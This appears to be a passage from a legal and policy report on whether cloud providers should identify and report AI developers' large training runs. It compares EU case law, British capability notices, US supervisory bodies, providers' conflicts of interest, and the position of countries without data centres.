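These cases mainly concern communications companies, but the 2020 judgment also applied to hosting companies. It held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), read with the Charter, forbids general and indiscriminate retention of personal data connected with hosting services. A cloud provider's chip counts reveal little about anyone's private life, but logs of when and where each of the start-up's engineers connected are more like the data in these cases.

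### Suspicious clients and open registers

In *Michaud v. France* (2012), Patrick Michaud, a Paris lawyer, objected to professional rules that required lawyers to report clients they suspected of money laundering. He had not yet had to report anyone or been disciplined, but the Strasbourg court found a continuing interference with his professional communications because he had to comply or risk punishment.

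It upheld the duty for two reasons. The rules covered lawyers only when they handled certain financial or property transactions, or acted as trustees, and exempted their work in legal proceedings. Lawyers also sent their reports to the head of their bar, who checked them before anything reached the government's financial intelligence unit. A cloud provider does not owe its customers a lawyer's duty of confidentiality, so a court would probably protect the start-up less. But the French filter would be easy to copy. An independent body could reject poorly supported reports before an official saw the customer's name.

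Ten years later, in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), the Court of Justice ruled against a 2018 directive's opening of registers of companies' beneficial owners to the general public. The Court held that this seriously interfered with the owners' privacy and that neither transparency nor the fight against money laundering made it strictly necessary. An earlier rule had limited public access to people with a legitimate interest, and the Court held that the difficulty of defining that interest did not justify opening the registers to everyone. A 2024 law restored the restriction and gave access to, among others, journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering.

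Banks can still consult company ownership registers to check customers. It is unclear whether a cloud provider could use them to check who owns an AI start-up, so an EU identity-check rule would probably have to grant providers access explicitly.

### How far companies hold these rights

The start-up's rights are weaker than its founder's. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), a case about the publication of farm subsidies, the Court of Justice held that a company could invoke Articles 7 and 8 against publication only if its name identified a person. A start-up named after its founder might therefore have a claim that one with an invented name would lack. Its directors and engineers have data protection rights whatever the company is called.

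The Strasbourg court gives companies more protection, including some for business premises and correspondence. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), tax officials wanted to copy a whole server that three companies shared, including material irrelevant to taxes. The court treated this as an interference with the companies' rights but upheld it by five votes to two. The companies had received notice and could object, the copy stayed sealed while their objection was pending, and the officials had to return or destroy irrelevant material. The court also gave the state more leeway because the measure targeted companies rather than people. The judgment would help a start-up resist a demand to copy its rented machines without any safeguards, but it would not rule out a carefully supervised copy.

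EU law also protects companies against arbitrary official intervention in their affairs. In *État luxembourgeois v B* (2020), Luxembourg had ordered a company and a bank to hand over information about a taxpayer under investigation in Spain, and its law allowed no appeal. The Court of Justice held that a company facing a fine for disobeying the order could challenge it directly under Article 47, but that member states could require the taxpayer and others named in the information to rely on later remedies. This resembles the American position under *Patel*, the hotel register case, and would leave a cloud customer just as dependent on its provider to challenge an order.

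### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 imposes on private internet companies several duties of a kind that normally bind public bodies. It also forbids governments to impose on these companies a general duty to monitor the information they store or transmit, or to look actively for illegal activity. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the Court of Justice held that an earlier version of this ban ruled out a Belgian court's order requiring an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic permanently at its own expense. The Court found that the order also infringed the provider's freedom to conduct a business, which the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

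Cloud computing counts as hosting under the Act, so the ban applies. It would stop a government from making providers scan every customer's code and data for signs of dangerous AI. It probably would not stop a government from making them count rented chips, since they would be examining their own equipment rather than information customers store. Power and utilisation readings fall between the two, and no court has ruled on them.

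Hosting companies must also tell the authorities when they become aware of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. If one of the provider's employees came across plans for a biological weapon in the start-up's files, the provider would have to report them, but it would not have to search for them.

If a hosting company restricts a customer or suspends or ends their service because their information is illegal or violates its terms, it must give a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must set out the facts, the legal or contractual ground, whether software helped make the decision, and how the customer can challenge it. Online platforms must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and they may not decide those complaints by software alone. Their users can also take a dispute to a certified dispute body.

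The duty to give reasons covers cloud providers, but it may not apply to every ground for cutting off the start-up. A provider that cut off the start-up's access to 8,000 chips because its training data was illegal would have to explain the decision. A provider that did so because of the start-up's owners or the size of its training run could argue that it had not acted on the customer's "information". The complaint system would help the start-up most, but it generally does not apply to cloud infrastructure, because the Act defines platforms as services that spread information to the public and its preamble excludes services that only supply the underlying computers. Smaller platforms are also exempt.

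If the EU itself ordered the cut-off, the start-up would be better placed to challenge it. In the second *Kadi* judgment (2013), the Court of Justice required the EU to give specific reasons for freezing a Saudi businessman's assets and to support at least one of them with evidence. EU judges could examine secret material and decide whether security prevented its disclosure.

EU law has also addressed companies that drop customers out of caution. A 1996 regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland gave no reason when it ended its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli Iran, which was under such sanctions. The Court of Justice held in 2021 that if the evidence suggested the company was obeying the sanctions, the company had to prove that it had another reason. The regulation does not cover American chip controls, so a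 Chinese-owned customer in Frankfurt could not use it. A cloud rule could still shift the burden of proof in the same way, which would help customers who cannot find out why they lost service.

### EU rules on AI and cloud computing

The EU's AI Act does not require cloud providers to monitor training runs. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the "provider" of a model must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the 10²⁵ threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. "Provider" means the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The start-up would therefore report itself, and could argue in the notification that its model posed no systemic risk despite its size. The text, which includes the amendments of July 2026, gives cloud providers no role in this procedure. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission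 can also demand information from the model's developer.

The procedure for fining developers resembles what American due process would require of an agency. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a developer at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and access to the documents cited in them, minus business secrets. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see unredacted documents if they promise not to share them. A cloud rule could use the same arrangement for sensitive details of how a provider detects violations. In urgent cases, the European Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market after provisionally finding a violation.

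The Commission can also demand access to the infrastructure that hosts a model. A start-up that rents its machines would probably need its cloud provider's help to comply, but the start-up would still bear the legal duty.

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and reduce its dependence on foreign providers. The Commission's article-by-article explanation lists no duty to identify customers or monitor their training runs. One article would have the Commission track Europe's total computing capacity and demand. Others would create ratings for cloud services based on their independence from foreign control, and require public bodies to buy services with at least the lowest rating.

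The proposal reflects a different worry from the American one. Three foreign companies control more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and the Commission fears that decisions made abroad could interrupt European customers' service. A provider enforcing American chip rules in Frankfurt could cause such an interruption. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that some businesses, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory. The proposal was still going through the legislative process in November 2026.

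The EU's Data Act of 2023 restricts when a cloud provider may give foreign governments non-personal data held in the EU. If disclosure would conflict with European law, the provider may comply with a foreign demand only under an international agreement or if the foreign legal system meets certain conditions, including requiring reasons for such demands and allowing courts to review them. The provider must generally tell the customer before complying. The rule could limit American officials' access to the usage records of a customer in Frankfurt.

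### Testing a duty to report large runs

Suppose the EU required cloud providers to report any customer whose training run passed 10²⁵ operations, in order to find developers that had not notified the Commission. The duty would be suitable for that aim, even though a developer that used its own data centre or several providers might escape it. Self-reporting is less intrusive, but it fails when a developer stays silent. The Commission can question such a developer only if it already knows about the model.

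Whether the duty was strictly necessary would depend on its design. A rule that made every provider run a classifier on every customer would be hard to defend, since *La Quadrature du Net* allowed that kind of analysis only against serious threats to national security. The provider could start from its bills instead. An H100 working at full speed on 16-bit numbers would need about 2.8 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁵ operations:

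10²⁵ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2.8 million

With 8-bit numbers the figure is half that, or 1.4 million chip-hours. A provider renting out H100s could therefore ignore any customer who used less, as long as nobody split a run among several accounts. At $2 per chip-hour, that would exclude everyone who spent less than about $2.8 million.

The start-up's 11.52 million chip-hours are far above either limit. The provider could ask the start-up for proof that it had notified the Commission, and report its name and chip-hours only if the start-up provided none. The start-up might reply that its utilisation was too low to reach the threshold. Letting each provider choose how to measure utilisation would repeat the fault that Szpunar found in the Belgian law.

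At 40 per cent utilisation, the start-up would pass 10²⁵ operations on day 37. If it had not known in advance that it would, it could lawfully wait until about day 51 to notify the Commission. A provider that reported it on day 37 would make a law-abiding customer look suspect.

A rule limited to names, dates and chip-hours would probably survive a legal challenge, because it would reveal little about any person and affect few customers. The provider should send the customer a copy of the report, and the Commission should delete the report after matching it to a notification. A duty to report models that the provider considers dangerous would be much more vulnerable, because providers would have to exercise the independent judgment that the Court refused to require of platforms in the Polish case.

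### Capability notices in Britain

British law gives the government a stronger power to make companies help investigators. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to carry out warrants and similar authorisations. The Act defines operators broadly enough to include companies whose services help people create, manage or store communications, which covers at least some cloud providers.

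Before giving the notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company and consider the likely benefits, the number of users affected, the cost and the technical feasibility. The notice must be necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it, applying the principles courts use to review government decisions. Investigators need separate authorisation to obtain a customer's data. The company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists, so its customers usually cannot challenge it.

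Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the encryption keys for much of a user's iCloud data on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the data even when it receives a warrant. In February 2025 the press reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to retain access, and Apple withdrew the feature for British users. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, a court filing later indicated that the order covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world.

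Apple challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April 2025 the Tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret, according to 11KBW (2025), the chambers of some of Apple's barristers. That October the Financial Times reported that the government had replaced the order with one aimed at British users. The Tribunal soon dismissed Apple's case because of a "change in circumstances", according to *PI Apple TCN Challenge* by Privacy International, a campaign group that had brought its own case with co-claimants.

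Liberty (2026), another of the claimants, announced in August 2026 that Apple had filed a second complaint. Officials still would not confirm that any notice existed. In February, the information regulator (ICO) had upheld that refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision on a freedom of information request.

On 19 November 2026 the Tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the judges rejected the argument that confirmation would damage national security, because adversaries could learn nothing from it that they could not find elsewhere. The government says the notice only requires Apple to keep its existing ability to help, and that the government never has direct access to a company's systems. The Tribunal has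 not decided whether the notice is lawful and is due to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

The Strasbourg court's decision in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) will probably matter at that hearing. Russia had demanded that the messaging service Telegram help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. The court found that Telegram could not do this for end-to-end encrypted messages without weakening encryption for everyone, and held that the legal duty to decrypt them was disproportionate. The British government can point out that a judicial commissioner approves its notices, while Russian law gave the security services direct access with few safeguards. But the objection that millions of people lose protection because of a few suspects still applies when a commissioner has approved the notice.

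A notice to a cloud provider could affect the start-up in the same way. If the provider could no longer promise that only customers held the keys to their protected workspaces, it might withdraw confidential computing in Britain, as Apple withdrew its feature. The start-up would then lose protection for its model even though no one suspected it of wrongdoing. However, a notice can only support powers that already exist under the Act, and none of them is a general power to find out who is training large models.

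### Private bodies with public functions

A British customer refused service by a provider faces a question much like the American one. Section 6 of the Human Rights Act 1998 forbids public authorities from violating rights under the European Convention. The duty also applies to private bodies with "functions of a public nature", except when the particular act is private.

In *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), the council had placed an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease in a private care home and paid most of the fees. The company that ran the home wanted her to leave after a dispute with her family. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three to two that the company was not performing a public function. The majority considered it an ordinary business working for profit under a contract. Lord Bingham and Lady Hale dissented, emphasising that the state had taken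 responsibility for the care, paid for it and arranged it in the public interest. Parliament reversed the effect of the ruling in 2008 by extending the Human Rights Act to publicly arranged care in such homes.

The start-up would have a weaker case than the care home resident, because it pays for the chips itself and no public body arranged the rental. Its case would be stronger if Parliament gave providers coercive powers, such as the power to search customers' premises or ban customers from every other cloud. Parliament could also legislate for cloud customers as it did for care home residents, by declaring that a provider performs a public function when it refuses or reports someone under an AI rule.

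The start-up could also challenge the rule itself. Courts can strike down regulations that violate Convention rights unless an Act of Parliament requires the violation. If the Act itself causes the violation, courts can only declare it incompatible with the Convention, and the provider would have to keep obeying it until Parliament or ministers changed it.

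## Supervising the providers

A cloud provider that checks on AI developers will often be checking on its competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build AI models and also own shares in developers that rent their machines. Each has a financial reason to be strict with some customers and lenient with others.

### Landlords, investors and rivals

Much of what the public knows about these ties comes from the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based partly on documents the companies had to hand over. By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return, the developers promised to spend billions on their investors' cloud services.

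The investors also received information about their partners. One provider saw its partner's weekly revenue trends and customer counts. At least one had access to its partner's model output and planned to train its own models on it. One provider described its partnership in an internal document as a "crystal ball" for planning future data centres. Another company's document discussed the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research.

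The developers had agreed to these terms, and FTC staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two commissioners also dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). But a monitoring rule would give providers information about customers who never accepted them as partners. If the hypothetical start-up's provider ran a training classifier, it would know when the start-up's training run began and ended and how large it was. A rival's product team could use that to guess the model's cost and release date.

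The financial ties have grown since the FTC's study. In October 2025 Microsoft came to hold about 27 per cent of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on the same cloud.

A provider has a financial reason to be lenient with a company it partly owns. Suppose a rule used the penalties in the 2024 proposal but also covered American customers. If Microsoft failed to report a $500 million OpenAI training run and the government found out, the civil penalty could reach $1 billion. If Microsoft did report the run, and the report led to a suspension that cut the value of its stake in OpenAI by 1 per cent, it would lose $1.35 billion.

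### Separating the inspector from the competitor

One safeguard is to put compliance staff in a separate unit that cannot share customer data with the provider's AI researchers or salespeople. This separation is hard to maintain because the engineers who keep the machines running need many of the same readings as the compliance staff, and because people change jobs. FTC staff found that partner companies sometimes placed engineers inside each other's teams, which one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

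Limiting how the company may use the data would therefore matter more than limiting who can see it. American telecom law already requires a carrier that receives confidential information from another carrier in order to provide a service to use it only for that service, and not for its own marketing. The EU's Digital Markets Act also bars the largest platforms from using their business customers' private data to compete with them. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to apply that Act to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. A cloud rule could copy either provision, though a customer would still struggle to prove that a rival's well-timed product launch came from misused data.

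Outside auditors could look for such misuse, but they are weak when the company they audit hires them, as it usually does. *The New Gatekeepers* describes an FTC order that required Facebook to hire an auditor to certify its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse certification, and Facebook could then hire another auditor. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditor itself and making the provider pay.

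Auditors also need to look beyond paperwork. Van Loo recounts a case in which a health care company sent written reprimands to a telemarketer that was breaking the rules, but the company's representative then reassured the telemarketer, "I just have to cover all bases". A cloud provider could likewise keep a file of warnings to a favoured customer without intending to enforce them.

*Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, an article on immigration enforcement, describes a "monitoring paradox". Governments recruit gatekeepers because their skills and position let them detect wrongdoing easily, but the same advantages help them evade supervision. The article suggests that other private parties could help supervise them. Customers would have the strongest motive to monitor cloud providers, which is a practical reason to tell customers what the provider has reported.

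None of these safeguards removes a provider's conflict of interest when it decides whether to cut off a direct rival or a company it partly owns. Judges step aside from cases involving companies in which they hold shares. A provider could likewise pass such decisions to an official, who would have the provider's readings but no stake in the result. Since these rivals and partly owned companies would include many of the largest AI developers, the official might end up making most of the important decisions.

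### Resisting the government or working for it

Customers may also need protection from the government, and legal scholars disagree about how much protection large companies will provide. In *Surveillance Intermediaries*, Rozenshtein (2018) studied companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which hold the data investigators want. He argues that they have financial and ideological reasons to resist. They do so by insisting on the exact legal procedure, going to court, designing products that are harder to search, and rallying voters and legislators against surveillance.

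He thinks this can strengthen democratic control, because a public fight brings in Congress, the courts, and often other agencies with different priorities. But he does not treat the companies as reliable champions of the public. When a company redesigns a product so that a lawful warrant no longer works, it frustrates powers that elected legislators chose to grant. *Beware of Giant Tech Companies Bearing Jurisprudential Gifts* (2021) warns more bluntly against relying on them: "Giant tech companies are not our advocates."

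Van Loo studied large companies that regulators required to police other businesses. Facebook had to watch app developers, American Express its debt collectors, and BP the operators of offshore platforms. Regulators turned to these companies because they had more staff. Goldman Sachs had about 950 people in compliance in 2016, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had 416 to examine Goldman and many other large banks. The companies wrote inspection rights into their contracts and could stop dealing with violators, which can ruin a small business.

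*The New Gatekeepers* considers three ways of holding such companies to account. Courts can do little, because judges seldom treat private companies as part of the state, and laws on open records and agency procedure don't cover them. Consumers can punish a company only if they can see what it is doing and easily switch to another. The third way is oversight by a public agency, which Van Loo concludes is necessary. The CFPB, for example, found during routine examinations that credit agencies were not properly checking the businesses that supplied their data. Two years later, in 2017, it reported that their procedures had improved.

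If cloud providers behave as Rozenshtein describes, they will demand a subpoena before releasing usage records, publish the number of requests they receive and sell more confidential computing, partly so that they have less to hand over. They may instead behave like the companies in Van Loo's article, adding inspection clauses to their standard terms, dropping doubtful customers and keeping records to show BIS. The report's earlier examples include both kinds of behavior. Apple has fought orders in two countries, and Google moved location records onto users' phones. But several telephone companies helped the government without proper orders after 2001, and banks closed the accounts of whole groups of customers.

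The two accounts are compatible. A provider may fight a costly new rule in Washington while quietly dropping individual customers who could get it into trouble. It is more likely to resist a request if many customers would notice and leave if it gave in, and less likely if the agency making the request controls its supply of chips. It has the least reason to defend a customer that competes with it, because it then has a conflict of interest.

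Unlike the companies in Van Loo's article, cloud providers get their money from the businesses they are supposed to police, as auditors do. Van Loo's companies were usually customers of the businesses they policed, or controlled those businesses' access to the public, so they could be strict at little risk to themselves. A cloud provider still has more bargaining power than a start-up that cannot find chips elsewhere, but it may not have more than a developer that has promised to spend $250 billion.

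Van Loo warns that regulators may come to prefer an industry of a few large companies, because these are easier to supervise and their refusals to serve a customer have more effect. Three providers already sell two-thirds of cloud infrastructure, and compliance costs that are minor for Amazon could push smaller competitors out of the market.

### What existing supervisors can see and order

Bank examiners have the strongest combination of powers. They can read a bank's suspicious activity reports and the files behind them, and they can order it to change its procedures, fine it or limit its growth. These powers do not guarantee quick action. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Over six years it had failed to monitor about $18.3 trillion of transactions, 92 per cent of its transaction volume, although regulators and its own auditors had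 repeatedly warned it about its monitoring.

Examiners also look mainly for reports that a bank should have filed but didn't. They have much less reason to look for customers whom the bank reported or dropped by mistake. An agency that supervised cloud providers in the same way would add to their incentive to over-report.

The federal judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court review the government's secret applications. They can refuse them, demand changes or order the government to correct a violation, but they depend heavily on what the government tells them. In 2011 the government admitted that one form of collection under section 702 was picking up messages sent entirely within the United States, perhaps 56,000 a year. The court had approved the programme for about three years without knowing this. It held that the procedures violated the Fourth Amendment and made the government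 change them. Most surveillance abroad falls under Executive Order 12333, which the court does not supervise, and The Century Foundation calls those programmes "largely unchecked".

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can examine classified counterterrorism programmes, including some that never reach the court, but it can only advise. Its advice has sometimes been influential. In 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the bulk collection of Americans' phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended that programme the next year.

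In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one member on a board that needs three to act. A federal judge ruled that May that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The board kept its staff and its right to see documents, but without a quorum it could not start new investigations or issue recommendations as a board. If a president could dismiss the members of a cloud supervisor as easily, it would offer little protection against that president's officials.

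At Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, judicial commissioners approve the most intrusive warrants and technical capability notices in advance, and inspectors later examine how agencies used their powers. The Commissioner must publish the number of errors each year, and must tell a person about a serious error that affected them if disclosure is in the public interest. Yet inspectors did not discover that MI5, the domestic security service, had been storing intercepted data without the required safeguards. MI5 told the office in 2019, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal later ruled that the failings went back to late 2014.

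In both the American court's case and the British one, the supervisor found out because the organisation it supervised confessed. A cloud supervisor would need direct access to providers' logs and protection for employees who reported problems. It would also need to hear from customers, whose complaints could reveal mistakes that providers never report.

### Four systems compared

The table covers ordinary American wiretaps and leaves out emergencies and section 702. Under both cloud rules, the provider makes most decisions about individual customers.

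| | Bank suspicion reports | Telecom interception | 2024 cloud proposal | 2026 chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who picks the target?** | Bank staff and software | Investigators | Provider; Commerce Secretary for special measures | Exporter or data centre |
| **Who authorises?** | Nobody outside the bank | A judge | Nobody for a refusal or report; the Secretary for special measures | BIS, if someone applies for a licence; nobody for a refusal |
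| **Is the customer told?** | No | Usually within 90 days of the end | Provider sets the procedure; special measures are public | No general duty to tell |
| **Who reviews?** | Examiners review the bank's programme | The courts | BIS reviews the provider's programme | BIS investigates companies' compliance |
| **Who pays?** | Bank | Government | Provider | Exporter or data centre |
| **What remedy exists?** | Almost none for a report | Exclusion of some evidence; damages | Provider's own redress procedure; court challenge to special measures | Mostly a contract claim |

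The payment row helps explain the others. An investigator who has to pay for each wiretap has a reason to choose targets carefully, and the annual report shows Congress what the money bought. When the provider pays, officials can demand more checks without asking for a larger budget.

### Errors, records and expiry dates

Published error rates would make supervision easier. Each provider could publish how many customers it flagged, reported, paused and refused in a year, how many appealed, and how many of those won. It should give separate figures for competitors and for companies in which it owns shares. If a provider flagged 8 per cent of its rivals' large training runs and 1 per cent of its partners', an inspector would know to examine that difference first.

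Appeals reveal only some wrongful refusals and none of the violators a provider missed. In the earlier example, a provider with 500 large customers, 5 of them violators, would clear about 471 customers, including an average of 0.5 violators. An auditor who checked 50 of the cleared customers at random would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding a violator.

Inspectors could learn more by posing as customers. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman did this with firms that set up companies for clients. They sent more than 7,400 emails requesting untraceable shell companies. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent they asked for no identity documents at all. A cloud inspector could do the same with invented start-ups, some with a badly hidden parent company in Shenzhen, and withdraw each order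 before paying for any chips.

Record-keeping rules, including those for banks and those in the 2024 proposal, usually set a minimum retention period. Customers also need a maximum, particularly for detailed usage readings that a competitor or an intruder could exploit. After a few months, a provider could delete the readings of customers it had cleared and keep only the dates and the decision. The government's copy needs a time limit too, or a mistaken report could count against a start-up each time it applied for a licence or a public contract.

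An expiry date can force legislators to reconsider a power, as happened in 2026, when Congress let section 702 lapse. But renewal can also become a formality. The 2021 order on cloud identity checks depends on an emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign hacking. The president must renew the emergency every year, and Obama, Trump and Biden all did so with little public debate. Congress could give an expiry date more force by making renewal depend on the published error figures. The Export Control Reform Act, which supports the 2026 rule, has no expiry date.

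Providers that report in bad faith should also be liable for the harm. Banks have very broad immunity for their reports, but Congress wrote a narrower version for companies that report images of child sexual abuse. Those companies lose their protection if they act with actual malice or for a purpose unrelated to their reporting duties. The same exception would cover a provider that reported a rival in order to delay its model. A provider that had merely made a mistake would keep its immunity, which should ease the usual concern that fear of lawsuits will discourage honest reports. A rival could sue, however, only if it learned of the report.

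### Countries without a vote

All of these safeguards depend on a legislature or regulator with power over the provider, and most countries have little. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, counted where three American and three Chinese cloud companies offered AI chips in October 2023. They found the companies' data centres in only 39 countries and territories, and Nvidia's AI chips in 30 of those. The United States and China had 49 of the 101 cloud regions with such chips. (A region is a group of linked data centres.)

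They sorted the world into three groups. The "Compute North" is the United States, China and 15 others, including Britain, Japan, India and Singapore, which all had chips suitable for training advanced models at the time. The "Compute South" is 13 places, such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, with older chips better suited to running finished models. Everywhere else is the "Compute Desert", which includes some rich countries and all of the world's poorer ones.

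A government in the Compute North could require developers to pass an audit before they trained a model in a local data centre. One in the Compute South could control which models ran on local machines but would have less influence over how developers built them. A government in the Compute Desert would have no local cloud data centre with AI chips to regulate. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted cloud regions rather than chips, and left out private clusters and Google's own processors. The map has also changed since their count. The United Arab Emirates had no qualifying region in 2023, but in May 2025 it announced a large AI campus with American partners.

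Hosting the machines does not give a government full control of them either, because, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues note, providers also answer to their home countries. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators can demand data from American companies wherever the companies store it, and Chinese intelligence law may have a similar reach. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost his Microsoft email account after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

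The 2026 chip rule makes this dependence explicit. Five countries now need American licences because of the risk of diversion: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, which were in the Compute South, and Singapore, which was in the Compute North. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also downgrade a country's standing in the export control system if it tolerates evasion. Even a Malaysian data centre with no Chinese customers must therefore wait for American approval before it can buy more chips. Its owners can send comments to BIS, but they can't vote out the officials responsible for the decision.

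According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the Trump administration has imposed many of the Diffusion Rule's customer checks and security requirements through individual licences and agreements with particular governments rather than through a general rule. A start-up in the Gulf may therefore have to pass identity checks that its government agreed to in return for chips, even though the start-up has never seen the terms.

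American allies have had similar worries. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, wrote that allies might object to Washington's power to order a provider to cut off AI customers without clearly explaining how it makes those decisions. A group of French experts had warned President Macron that the American reporting plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could slow AI development in other countries.

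Allison and Triolo suggest that developers could report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. American providers would only confirm that a developer had notified its government and would not routinely send the details to the US government. A French start-up, for example, could then challenge its regulator in a French court. The hard cases are countries outside the agreement, above all China, and governments that sign it but ignore violations.

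It would help countries in the Compute Desert less. A developer in Nigeria, which had none of the counted cloud regions in 2023, could report to Nigerian officials and still lose access to its machines in Virginia. Nigeria would have no data centre to use as leverage, so the agreement would have to entitle its government to an explanation and a review.
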